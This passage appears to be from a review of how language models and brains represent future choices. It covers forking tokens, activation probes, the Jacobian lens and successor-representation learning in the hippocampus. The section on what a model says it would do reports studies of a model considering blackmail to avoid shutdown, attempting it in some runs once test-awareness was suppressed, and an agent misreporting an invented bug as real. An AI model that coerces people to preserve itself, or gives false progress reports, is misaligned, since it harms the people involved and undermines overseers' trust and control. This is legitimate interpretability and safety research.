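In one example from Bigelow and colleagues, a model has to name the British head of state and starts by stating the year. Suppose it writes 2021 with probability 0.6 and 2024 with probability 0.4, and then names King Charles with probability 0.05 after 2021 and 0.9 after 2024. Before it writes the year, the probability that it will name King Charles is $0.6\times0.05+0.4\times0.9=0.39$. Once it has written 2021, the probability falls to 0.05. Bigelow and colleagues call a token that changes the outcome this much a forking token.

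Bigelow and colleagues found many such tokens across seven tasks. In one factual question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until the 34th token, after which nearly all the texts ended with the wrong name, Mia Sara. Some forks were at unexpected places, such as punctuation marks or a choice between "that" and "who". They suggest that a model with forks like these may settle the outcome as it writes instead of planning it beforehand.

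The text so far determines the network's activations, so two runs with the same text also have the same internal plan, if they have one. If those runs then end in different answers, the plan can't have fixed the answer. It may still have narrowed the possibilities, for example to two names.

### What the activations add to the text

Resampling reveals the branches of the model's policy whether or not the network represents them. But it takes millions of tokens for a single answer, according to Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* A later paper, *Forking Fast* (2026), is about estimating the model's uncertainty over these branches more efficiently. Zur and colleagues instead looked for this uncertainty in the activations of Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model than the one in Demircan and colleagues' study.

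They trained a linear probe to predict the distribution of final answers from the activations at each token. A probe could do this partly from the meaning of the text, which any capable model represents, so they trained another probe on the activations of a different model, Gemma 2 2B, as it read the same text. The table shows each prediction's error, measured as KL divergence and averaged over ten maths questions. The probe results are for the eighth layer.

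| Source of the prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| All answers equally likely | 1.53 |
| Always the most common answer | 0.85 |
| Gemma's activations | 0.19 |
| Llama's own activations | 0.11 |

Llama's activations gave the best predictions, but Gemma's gave about 90 per cent of the same improvement over always choosing the most common answer. Most of the information is therefore available to another model given the same text. The remaining difference may reflect something particular to Llama, or it may arise because Gemma is smaller. The researchers tested the probes on held-out positions in the answers, where neighbouring tokens often have almost the same distribution, so the low errors may not carry over to new questions.

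A distribution of answers corresponds to the value of a state, which averages over all the branches of the policy. A network could store that average without representing any one branch. Separate predictions for each possible next token would be better evidence that it represents the branches, because the network would have to distinguish what follows "2021" from what follows "2024" before it writes either.

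In another test, Zur and colleagues tried to steer the model towards a chosen answer. They took the average activations from 500 texts that ended in that answer, subtracted the average from 500 that did not, and added the difference to the activations as the model wrote. In one example, the model had to work out the profit or loss on a book, and the correct answer was a 3 per cent profit. Steering towards that answer worked fairly well until the model wrote "loss" at token 114, and it almost never worked after that. Across token positions in this example, the success of steering correlated at 0.57 with the probability that the model would give the correct answer without steering, with both on a logarithmic scale.

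Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best while other continuations are still possible, but the result doesn't require the network to represent those continuations. After the word "loss", steering has to overcome the model's tendency to stay consistent with the text already written. This would make steering fail even if the network represented nothing beyond the next word.

More recent work suggests that the text a model has written does not fully determine what it writes next. Models that write out their reasoning sometimes propose an answer and then backtrack. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers changed how often this happened by adding an internal confidence signal at the end of the sentence that proposed the answer. This worked more reliably than rewriting the text to sound confident or unsure.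 *U-Space* (2026) uses activations to separate kinds of uncertainty, such as ambiguity and conflicting evidence. Adding the direction for ambiguity made a model less confident in the part of its reasoning the researchers targeted. Neither result shows which continuations the model is uncertain between.

Some choices may already be settled when a model writes out reasons for and against them. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), simple probes predicted, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would call an external tool. They were right more than 90 per cent of the time for two models on two benchmarks, and changing the activations could influence the decision. Part of this accuracy could come from how clear the request is, and a control like Zur and colleagues' use of Gemma would help to separate that effect from an early decision. The probes also became significantly less accurate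 while the model was reasoning.

### Planned words

A poem gives a model a reason to look ahead, because the rhyme at the end of a line limits the words that can lead up to it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, the lens uses the matrix

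$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

which describes how a small change in the activations at token $t$ affects the final layer at the same token or a later one, $t'$. The average covers many positions in a thousand texts. Multiplying a layer's activations by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's own output stage gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. A high score means that these activations tend to make the model use that word at some point, though not necessarily next.

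The researchers gave the model a first line about a soldier marching into the night. Before the model wrote any of the second line, the lens showed "fight". The model ended the line with "the coming fight". When the researchers swapped the strengths of "fight" and "light" in the activations, the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended with "morning light". The planned rhyme therefore affected the word before it, which answers the objection that reading activations may find information the network doesn't use.

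Similar exchanges worked in tasks other than the rhyme. To complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model has to represent "spider" without writing the word. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. In 50 prompts of this kind, an exchange produced the answer that matched the new word 70 per cent of the time. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, a post about the lens, reproduces a small example on an open model.

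In the poem, the model was already going to write the line with "fight", and the researchers introduced "light". Like the experiment that steered Sokoban agents onto a longer route, this one shows that the model can carry out another plan when someone installs it. It doesn't show that the model had considered ending the line with "light" before the researchers intervened.

### Words that stay unwritten

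The lens picks up words that the model never writes. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it, the lens also gave scores to other candidates. Just before the model answered, the lens usually ranked ten candidates in nearly the same order as the model's output probabilities did. The network thus represents alternatives to the next word, as it must to choose among them at random, but we can infer little from this about longer continuations.

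In other cases, unwritten words may not be alternatives. As the model silently counted the characters in a line of 40, the lens showed "forty" along with 39, 41 and 43. These could be rival answers or numbers with similar representations. After the model had read a few animals in a list, the lens showed nearly all 80 animals on the list, including ones the model had not reached. Gurnee and colleagues think the words together represent the category, which seems more likely than 80 separate forecasts of the next word.

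A choice between two strategies is closer to our question. The model read a record of past choices that ended in A, with a report that the last one had made it happy or sad. It then had to repeat A or switch to B. Although the prompt named both strategies, by its end the lens strongly showed the selected one, which suited the report, and little of the rejected one. Swapping the strategies reversed the model's choice in both directions.

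This is weak evidence that the rejected strategy was absent. The part of the activations that the lens can describe with a few words accounts for at most 10 per cent of their variation, and the model uses some information that doesn't appear there. For example, the model can break lines at the right width without any number showing in the lens. The lens also shows only concepts that correspond to a single token.

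In one safety test, the model, acting as an email assistant, learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Before the model replied, the lens showed unwritten words such as "leverage" and "threatening". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. Gurnee and colleagues interpret the words as a sign that it was considering coercion. But anyone who understood the emails would see the opportunity for blackmail, whether or not they considered taking it. The researchers acknowledge that the lens lists concepts without showing how they fit together, so we can't tell who would threaten whom, or what the model would expect to happen next.

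### What a model says it would do

We can also ask a language model what it would do in a certain situation. To test the answer fairly, we would put the model in that situation in a separate conversation and compare what it does with what it predicted. We would also need another model to make the same prediction, because a model may have learned from its training text how AI assistants usually behave. If the other model predicts the behaviour equally well, the first model's answer need not depend on anything it knows about itself.

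Models can report some things about their current state. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it noticed. When they added the direction for "lightning" while the model was reading the question, it named lightning only at the point where its answer called for the thought. It named the added concept in most trials. However, that concept was already in the activations. To say what it would do in a hypothetical situation, a model also has to work out how it would respond there.

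A model's stated preference can be a poor guide to what it writes after a choice it would not have made. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and lower food costs, then wrote the start of its answer themselves, using the option it had rejected. In 88 per cent of cases, the model went on to argue for that option, and it never returned to argue for the one it had preferred. The word "BUT" was strongly active in the lens immediately after the forced choice, so the network registered some conflict.

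Recognising a situation as hypothetical can also change what a model does. In the blackmail test, the model wrote in 71 per cent of runs that the scenario was a test. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", that share fell to 3 per cent, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. A model's statement about a hypothetical case could therefore match its behaviour in an obvious test but not in a case it takes to be real.

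Another experiment tested whether changing what a model would say if asked also changes what it does. Gurnee and colleagues took unfinished tasks, added a question asking the model to reflect on its principles, and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on the reflections. Later tests left out this question. In one, the model played an agent that had invented a software bug and was asked for a progress report. On a scale from 0 for admitting the invention to 1 for presenting the bug as real, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22, while the same removal left the original model's score at 0.25.

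So the improvement in this test depended largely on concepts that the model had learned to express in a continuation it did not write. In another test, where the model's instructions contained a hidden order to deceive users, removing such concepts reversed only part of the improvement. Neither result shows that the model predicts its own reflection before it acts, because training on thousands of honest reflections could have made these concepts more active in general even if it makes no such prediction.

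## Where brains and artificial agents differ

Researchers have found that a language model's activations and the firing of place cells in rats both somewhat resemble a successor representation (SR). But brains and artificial agents may learn their predictions in different ways, and how they learn affects which policies the predictions are about. The designer of an artificial agent chooses the target policy and supplies the data. In a brain, a connection between two neurons can change only in response to signals that reach it, so details such as the order in which neurons fire can affect which policy the brain's predictions are about.

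| | Rats and people | Artificial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Policies covered | Mainly practised ones, perhaps also random movement | Whatever the designer chose, from one policy to a large family (forward–backward representations) |
| Stored or worked out when needed | Probably both, and recordings rarely settle which | Known from the design: stored as successor features, worked out in MuZero's search |
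| Time scales | Several, which vary along the hippocampus and are longer in prefrontal cortex | Usually one discount factor, though Horde can use many |
| Experience of policies not followed | Replay, sometimes of routes the animal has never run | Random exploration, data from other policies, simulation |
| After the world changes | Behaviour can adapt on the first trial, while place fields may take several laps or not change | A stored map adapts to new rewards at once but needs new experience of changed passages |

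### Learning a map from the timing of spikes

The TD update for a successor map needs a separate error for every pair of places. Dopamine neurons are thought to broadcast a single error about reward, and Bono and colleagues point out that it is unclear how one such signal could carry all these errors. *Rapid learning of predictive maps with STDP and theta phase precession* (George, de Cothi and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the hippocampus could learn the map without these errors.

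Their model uses spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), a learning rule that experimenters have observed in hippocampal neurons. The connection from one neuron to another gets stronger if the first fires just before the second, and weaker if it fires just after. In the model, the strengthening effect fades over about 20 milliseconds and the weakening effect over about 40. A rat takes seconds to run the length of a corridor, so this rule alone seems to act over far too short a time to connect the places along the way.

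Theta phase precession offers a solution. When a rat enters a cell's place field, the cell fires late in each cycle of the theta rhythm, then progressively earlier as the rat crosses the field. Cells with overlapping fields therefore fire within a single cycle in the order the rat enters their fields, which produces the theta sweeps. Suppose a rat follows the always-left policy in our maze and the fields at A and C overlap. In each cycle, the cell for A fires a few milliseconds before the cell for C. This strengthens the connection from A's cell in CA3 to C's cell in CA1 and weakens the connection from C's cell in CA3 to A's cell in CA1. Later, when the rat is at A, the CA1 cell for C will already be active.

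The sweeps compress the rat's run in time. If the rat moves at speed $v_A$ and the sweep moves relative to it at speed $v_S$, a learning window of length $\tau$ covers a stretch of running that lasts

$$\tau'=\tau\,\frac{v_A+v_S}{v_A}.$$

A sweep at 5 metres per second covers 0.175 metres in a 35-millisecond window, and a rat running at 0.15 metres per second takes about 1.2 seconds to cover that distance. George and colleagues treat their own estimate as very rough, because its margin of error is larger than the estimate.

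They also show why a rule about spike order should resemble TD learning. Under certain conditions, a version of TD learning that reaches the same final map changes the connection from cell $j$ to cell $i$ at the rate

$$\frac{dM_{ij}}{dt}=\eta\,(f_i\,e_j-\psi_i\,f_j).$$

Here $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the firing rates for places $i$ and $j$, $e_j$ is a fading trace of cell $j$'s recent firing, and $\psi_i$ is the current prediction for place $i$. The first term strengthens the connection when the rat reaches $i$ soon after $j$. The second weakens it whenever $j$ fires, in proportion to how strongly the network already predicts $i$. STDP matches the first term closely but the second only loosely, because STDP weakens connections based on the order of the spikes, not on the current prediction.

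George and colleagues simulated a rat running one way round a 5-metre loop for 30 minutes, with 50 place cells in CA3. With phase precession, the connections learned by STDP accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in a map that TD learning produced from the same run. Without it, they accounted for 63 per cent, and learning was more than four times slower. In two connected rooms, STDP with precession reached 74 per cent. These figures are based on correlations, so they measure how well the pattern of the connections matches, but not their overall size. The STDP rule can't learn very long-range predictions because it can't build a new prediction on an existing one.

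### A map of movement without direction

When George and colleagues removed phase precession, the map stopped reflecting which way the rat ran. This is because strengthening is 2.5 times as strong as weakening but lasts half as long, so spikes that arrive in no particular order produce a slight net strengthening. Cells with overlapping fields then become connected in both directions, and the result is close to the SR of a rat that wanders with no preferred direction.

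Many CA3 place cells show little or no phase precession. George and colleagues suggest that these cells might learn a map for random movement while the others learn a map for the current policy. The random-movement map would be a biological counterpart to the default policy in Piray and Daw's linear reinforcement learning, and it could explain why participants in Musial and colleagues' experiment seemed to use a random-policy map. A rat with both maps would hold expectations about a policy it had never practised. But the cells need to fire to learn, so the random-movement map would still be blank for places the rat had never visited.

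Keck, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of symmetry in local learning rules on predictive neural representations*, study a rule that ignores order altogether. Experiments suggest that connections between CA3 cells can strengthen when two cells fire close together, whichever fires first. Keck and colleagues prove that under suitable conditions a network with a rule of this kind learns the SR for

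$$P_{\text{sym}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{\text{forward}}+P_{\text{backward}}),$$

where $P_{\text{forward}}$ contains the probabilities of the next place and $P_{\text{backward}}$ those of the previous one.

Suppose C in our maze leads back to S, so that the always-left agent loops from S to A to C. With $\gamma=0.9$, its true SR row for S is S 3.69, A 3.32, C 2.99. Under the symmetric rule, the row becomes S 3.79, A 3.10, C 3.10. An agent that looped in the opposite direction would learn the same row. The map therefore includes a step from S straight to C that the agent never takes. This expectation comes from the learning rule rather than from experience, and it is accurate only if the passage works in both directions. The map still contains nothing about B or E, because reversing the agent's steps cannot take it anywhere new.

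In Keck and colleagues' simulations, agents with a symmetric map were better than agents with an ordinary map at reaching a new goal without relearning the map when the environment was also symmetric, but worse when it was not. The model also has a symmetric rule in CA3 and an order-sensitive one in CA1. Its CA3 fields shift less than its CA1 fields as a simulated rat repeats a route, which agrees with recordings. A symmetric rule might also help explain why activity in Ekman and colleagues' participants faded with distance forwards and backwards along the sequence of dots, though nobody has tested this.

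### Replaying a route the animal did not take

Bono and colleagues' network can learn predictions over several seconds without theta sweeps. When a rat steps from A to C, the CA3 cell for A stops firing and the one for C starts. C's cell activates the CA1 cells for the places it already predicts. These CA1 cells fire shortly after the last spikes from A's cell, which strengthens the connections from A's cell to them. A thus acquires C's predictions, as in the TD update. A separate part of the learning rule weakens a connection each time its CA3 cell fires, by an amount that depends on the connection's strength. The two changes cancel when the prediction is correct, so the network doesn't need an error signal from elsewhere in the brain.

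Bono and colleagues prove that this rule is equivalent to TD($\lambda$), a family of algorithms in which $\lambda$ determines how much the agent relies on its existing predictions. In the network, $\lambda$ depends on how long the activity stays at each place, so the same rule gives ordinary TD learning at normal speed ($\lambda$ close to 0) and learning from whole sequences during replay ($\lambda$ close to 1).

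In a simulated random walk, learning from replay alone was fast but stayed noisy, while learning from behaviour alone started slowly but ended with a smaller error. A network that replayed often at first and less often later learned quickly and also ended with a small error. Rats also replay more in new environments, though Bono and colleagues acknowledge that an animal learning a world model might do the same.

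Replay can also change which policy the map describes. Bono and colleagues simulated an experiment in which rats received shocks at the end of the dark half of a track. The rats then avoided the dark half, and replayed the path to the shock when they reached the middle of the track. A simulated rat that replayed this path each time it reached the middle also learned to stay away. Without replay, it kept exploring the dark half even when the researchers doubled the number of ordinary updates, so the content of the replay mattered more than the amount of learning.

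However, the replayed path always continued to the shock, whereas a real rat could turn back. The simulated rat's map mixed the rat's own behaviour with a policy of running straight into danger, so a few steps into the dark may have looked riskier than they were. An artificial agent that learns from another policy's data can avoid this mixing because its learning rule can keep a separate prediction for each target policy. Bono and colleagues' rule does not label experiences with the policy they came from.

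### Stored answers and answers worked out on the spot

A network of neurons could also calculate the successor representation when it needs it. Vértes and Sahani (2019), in *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments*, describe several ways to obtain the same predictions for an animal that is unsure where it is. The animal can learn them by TD while awake, or from sequences that its own model generates during sleep. Or it can store only single steps and let activity spread along them:

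$$\tau\,\frac{dx}{dt}=-x+\gamma\,Tx+\mu.$$

Here $\mu$ represents where the animal thinks it is, $T$ contains the one-step transitions under its policy, and $x$ is the network's activity. The activity settles at $(I-\gamma T)^{-1}\mu$, which is the SR for the animal's estimated position. For the always-left agent at S, an activity of 1 at S spreads to A as 0.9 and then to C as 0.81, the same values a stored map would produce.

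An experimenter who records only the final activity therefore can't tell which method the animal uses. The methods give different results when a passage changes. Like Russek and colleagues' agent that recalculates its map from single steps, this network would account for the change at once but still assume the old policy. To evaluate the always-right policy, the network would need a different $T$, and the animal would have to know which steps belong in it.

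At least some of the map seems to build up gradually. George and colleagues cite recordings in which place fields in CA1 widened over roughly the first ten laps of a track. In their simulation, fields reached 75 per cent of their final extent after 9.6 laps. Rats can respond to change much faster. Duvelle and colleagues' rats were already avoiding locked doors within the first quarter of a session, so their decisions probably didn't depend on a slowly learned map alone.

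### Near and distant futures

A successor map with one discount factor mixes up how likely a visit is with how soon it will happen. With $\gamma=0.9$, an entry of 0.81 could mean that the agent is certain to visit a place in two steps, or that it has a 90 per cent chance of visiting in one step. A second map with $\gamma=0.5$ separates the two cases, since the entries would be 0.25 and 0.45. Mehrotra and Dubé describe a proposal by Momennejad and Howard that extends this idea to a set of maps, from which the brain could recover the order of future places. The proposal predicts cells that become active at particular distances from a goal, and researchers have found such cells in bats and mice.

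The hippocampus might obtain several time scales from its place fields, which get larger from one end of the hippocampus to the other. George and colleagues simulated small, medium and large fields together. When every cell could connect to every other, the small fields took on the long time scale of the large ones, and all the predictions became similar. The three time scales stayed separate when cells could connect only to others with fields of the same size. This may be why the brain arranges these cells by field size.

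Time scales in the brain may also vary with the situation. In Bono and colleagues' network, the discount falls off exponentially with the number of places but hyperbolically with the time spent in one place. Hyperbolic discounting would explain why many people prefer \$100 today to \$101 tomorrow, but \$101 in 31 days to \$100 in 30. Changing how strongly cells fire at a place changes the discount there, which would let the brain give extra weight to landmarks or rewards.

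None of this increases the number of policies the maps cover. A rat with maps at ten time scales for the always-left policy knows more about when it will reach C, but no more about what would happen if it went right twice.

### Rats, people and algorithms in one maze

Comparisons between brains and algorithms are often hard to interpret because the tasks differ. de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, avoided this problem by giving nine rats, 18 people and three kinds of algorithm the same sequence of 25 changing mazes. The choices of both species were most like those of the SR agent.

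The researchers first made each algorithm follow the route that a rat or person had taken, so that it learned from the same experience. At each step, they calculated the probability that the algorithm would have chosen the same next move as the rat or person. The SR agent best predicted the moves in 70 per cent of the human trials and 60 per cent of the rat trials. They then let the algorithms choose their own routes, with 100 simulations for each individual. The SR agent's routes were again the closest overall to those the rats and people had taken.

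The agent with a world model reached the goal more often than the rats did, and more often than people did in the early trials of each layout, which made it a worse model of the animals. In the first five trials of a new layout, however, people's routes were closer to those of the world-model agent, and in the last five to those of the SR agent. People may plan when a layout is new and rely on stored predictions once they know it. But the starting points also became harder over the ten trials, so the change could reflect longer routes as well as growing familiarity.

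The ranking of mazes by difficulty is weaker evidence. For people, it matched the SR agent's ranking better than either of the other agents' rankings. For rats, it matched the SR and world-model agents' rankings about equally well.

The comparison also tested particular versions of each algorithm. The SR agent did not replay past experience, although replay can make such an agent behave more like a planner. All the agents knew exactly where they were, whereas rats and people had to work out their position from a single black wall. The world-model agent always looked for the shortest path, but a rat may prefer a longer route that feels safer. An animal that planned with a world model might look less like this agent if it had different aims or an imperfect memory.

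### A deep agent with parts like a brain's

Deep networks also make it possible to compare activity inside an agent with activity inside a brain. In *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain*, Fang and Stachenfeld (2023) built an agent with three parts. An encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers $z$, a value network uses $z$ to choose actions, and a predictor estimates future values of $z$. The researchers treated these parts as counterparts of the visual cortex, the striatum and the hippocampus, respectively.

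The predictor's estimate $\hat z$ learns by reducing

$$\lVert \hat z(z_t,a_t)-z_{t+1}-\gamma\,\hat z(z_{t+1},a_{t+1})\rVert^2,$$

which is a TD error for successor features. A further term keeps the encoder from giving every image the same $z$. In most of the experiments, the agent moved at random while it learned. The next action $a_{t+1}$ came from this random behaviour, so with $\gamma$ above 0 the predictor learned about random movement. The value network used Q-learning and so learned about the best policy. One agent can therefore hold expectations about different policies in different parts, and a researcher who reads only the predictor would miss what guides the agent's choices.

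Learning to predict improves the agent's encoder, which helps the value network, but the agent doesn't use the predictor to plan. Fang and Stachenfeld suggest that the hippocampus may help other brain areas in the same way. If so, some predictive activity there would support learning without the animal using it to make decisions.

Simulations of published experiments tested whether the agent reproduced patterns seen in brains. The predictor developed place fields, which shifted backwards on a circular track and crowded near the reward. When rats alternate between left and right turns at the end of a corridor, their place cells respond differently on the two kinds of trip. The difference is largest at the start of the corridor and smallest in the middle. The agent needed both a memory of recent images and the predictive objective to reproduce this pattern. Changes in the encoder also resembled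 findings from the visual cortex of monkeys and mice.

Agents that predicted further ahead adapted faster when the goal moved. But when Fang and Stachenfeld scrambled the connections between places and kept the encoder fixed, agents trained to predict did worse than agents trained only to keep different images apart. The disadvantage grew when the agents had mostly followed their own policy in training instead of moving at random. An encoder shaped by one policy's predictions transferred poorly to an environment with different routes. The researchers tested only simple tasks and did not compare the value network with recordings from the striatum.

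### The same activity from different algorithms

Brains and artificial agents may use different algorithms despite these similarities. TD learning, STDP with theta sweeps, and Fang and Stachenfeld's deep network all produce place fields that shift backwards along a practised route. Such a shift in a rat is therefore evidence for prediction, but it doesn't identify which of these methods produced it. The brain could also use several of them at once.

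The algorithm matters when we want to know what an animal expects of policies it isn't following. It matters less for the policy the animal follows, because all these methods give roughly the same predictions there. After long practice at going left in our maze, a stored map, a symmetric map and a world model could produce similar activity at S, but they would differ about walking the route backwards, about a rerouted passage and about going right twice. Similar activity during practised behaviour is therefore weakest as evidence for the expectations that are hardest to observe.

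Researchers can investigate these differences much more easily in networks. They can record every activation, restore an earlier state and repeat a test with a single change. Fang and Stachenfeld could train the same agent without its predictive objective and see which patterns disappeared. In a living brain, experimenters record only a small sample of cells, and most interventions affect many cells at once. They also fit their decoders to the animal's actual behaviour. Such a decoder can recognise places along an unfamiliar route if the rat has visited them, but it has not been trained to recognise expectations about a different policy, because it has no examples of the rat following one.

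Experimenters may have to supply the policy themselves. *Goal-oriented representations in the human hippocampus during planning and navigation* reports an SR for a maze that participants had learned, simulated with a random policy and a discount factor of 0.3. The researchers justified the random policy by noting that participants had travelled each sequence equally often in both directions. This assumption is sensible for the task, but a match between such an SR and brain activity can't independently establish which policy the brain represents.

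Interventions that separate the learning rules would be more informative. George and colleagues predict that disrupting theta in a new environment should prevent place fields from stretching backwards, while disrupting it in a familiar one should leave existing stretched fields largely intact. Earlier experiments only partly support this. When researchers disrupt theta in a familiar environment, place cells can keep firing in roughly the same places, but the rats become worse at reaching a hidden goal they had already learned to find. So theta may be needed to use the map as well as to learn it.
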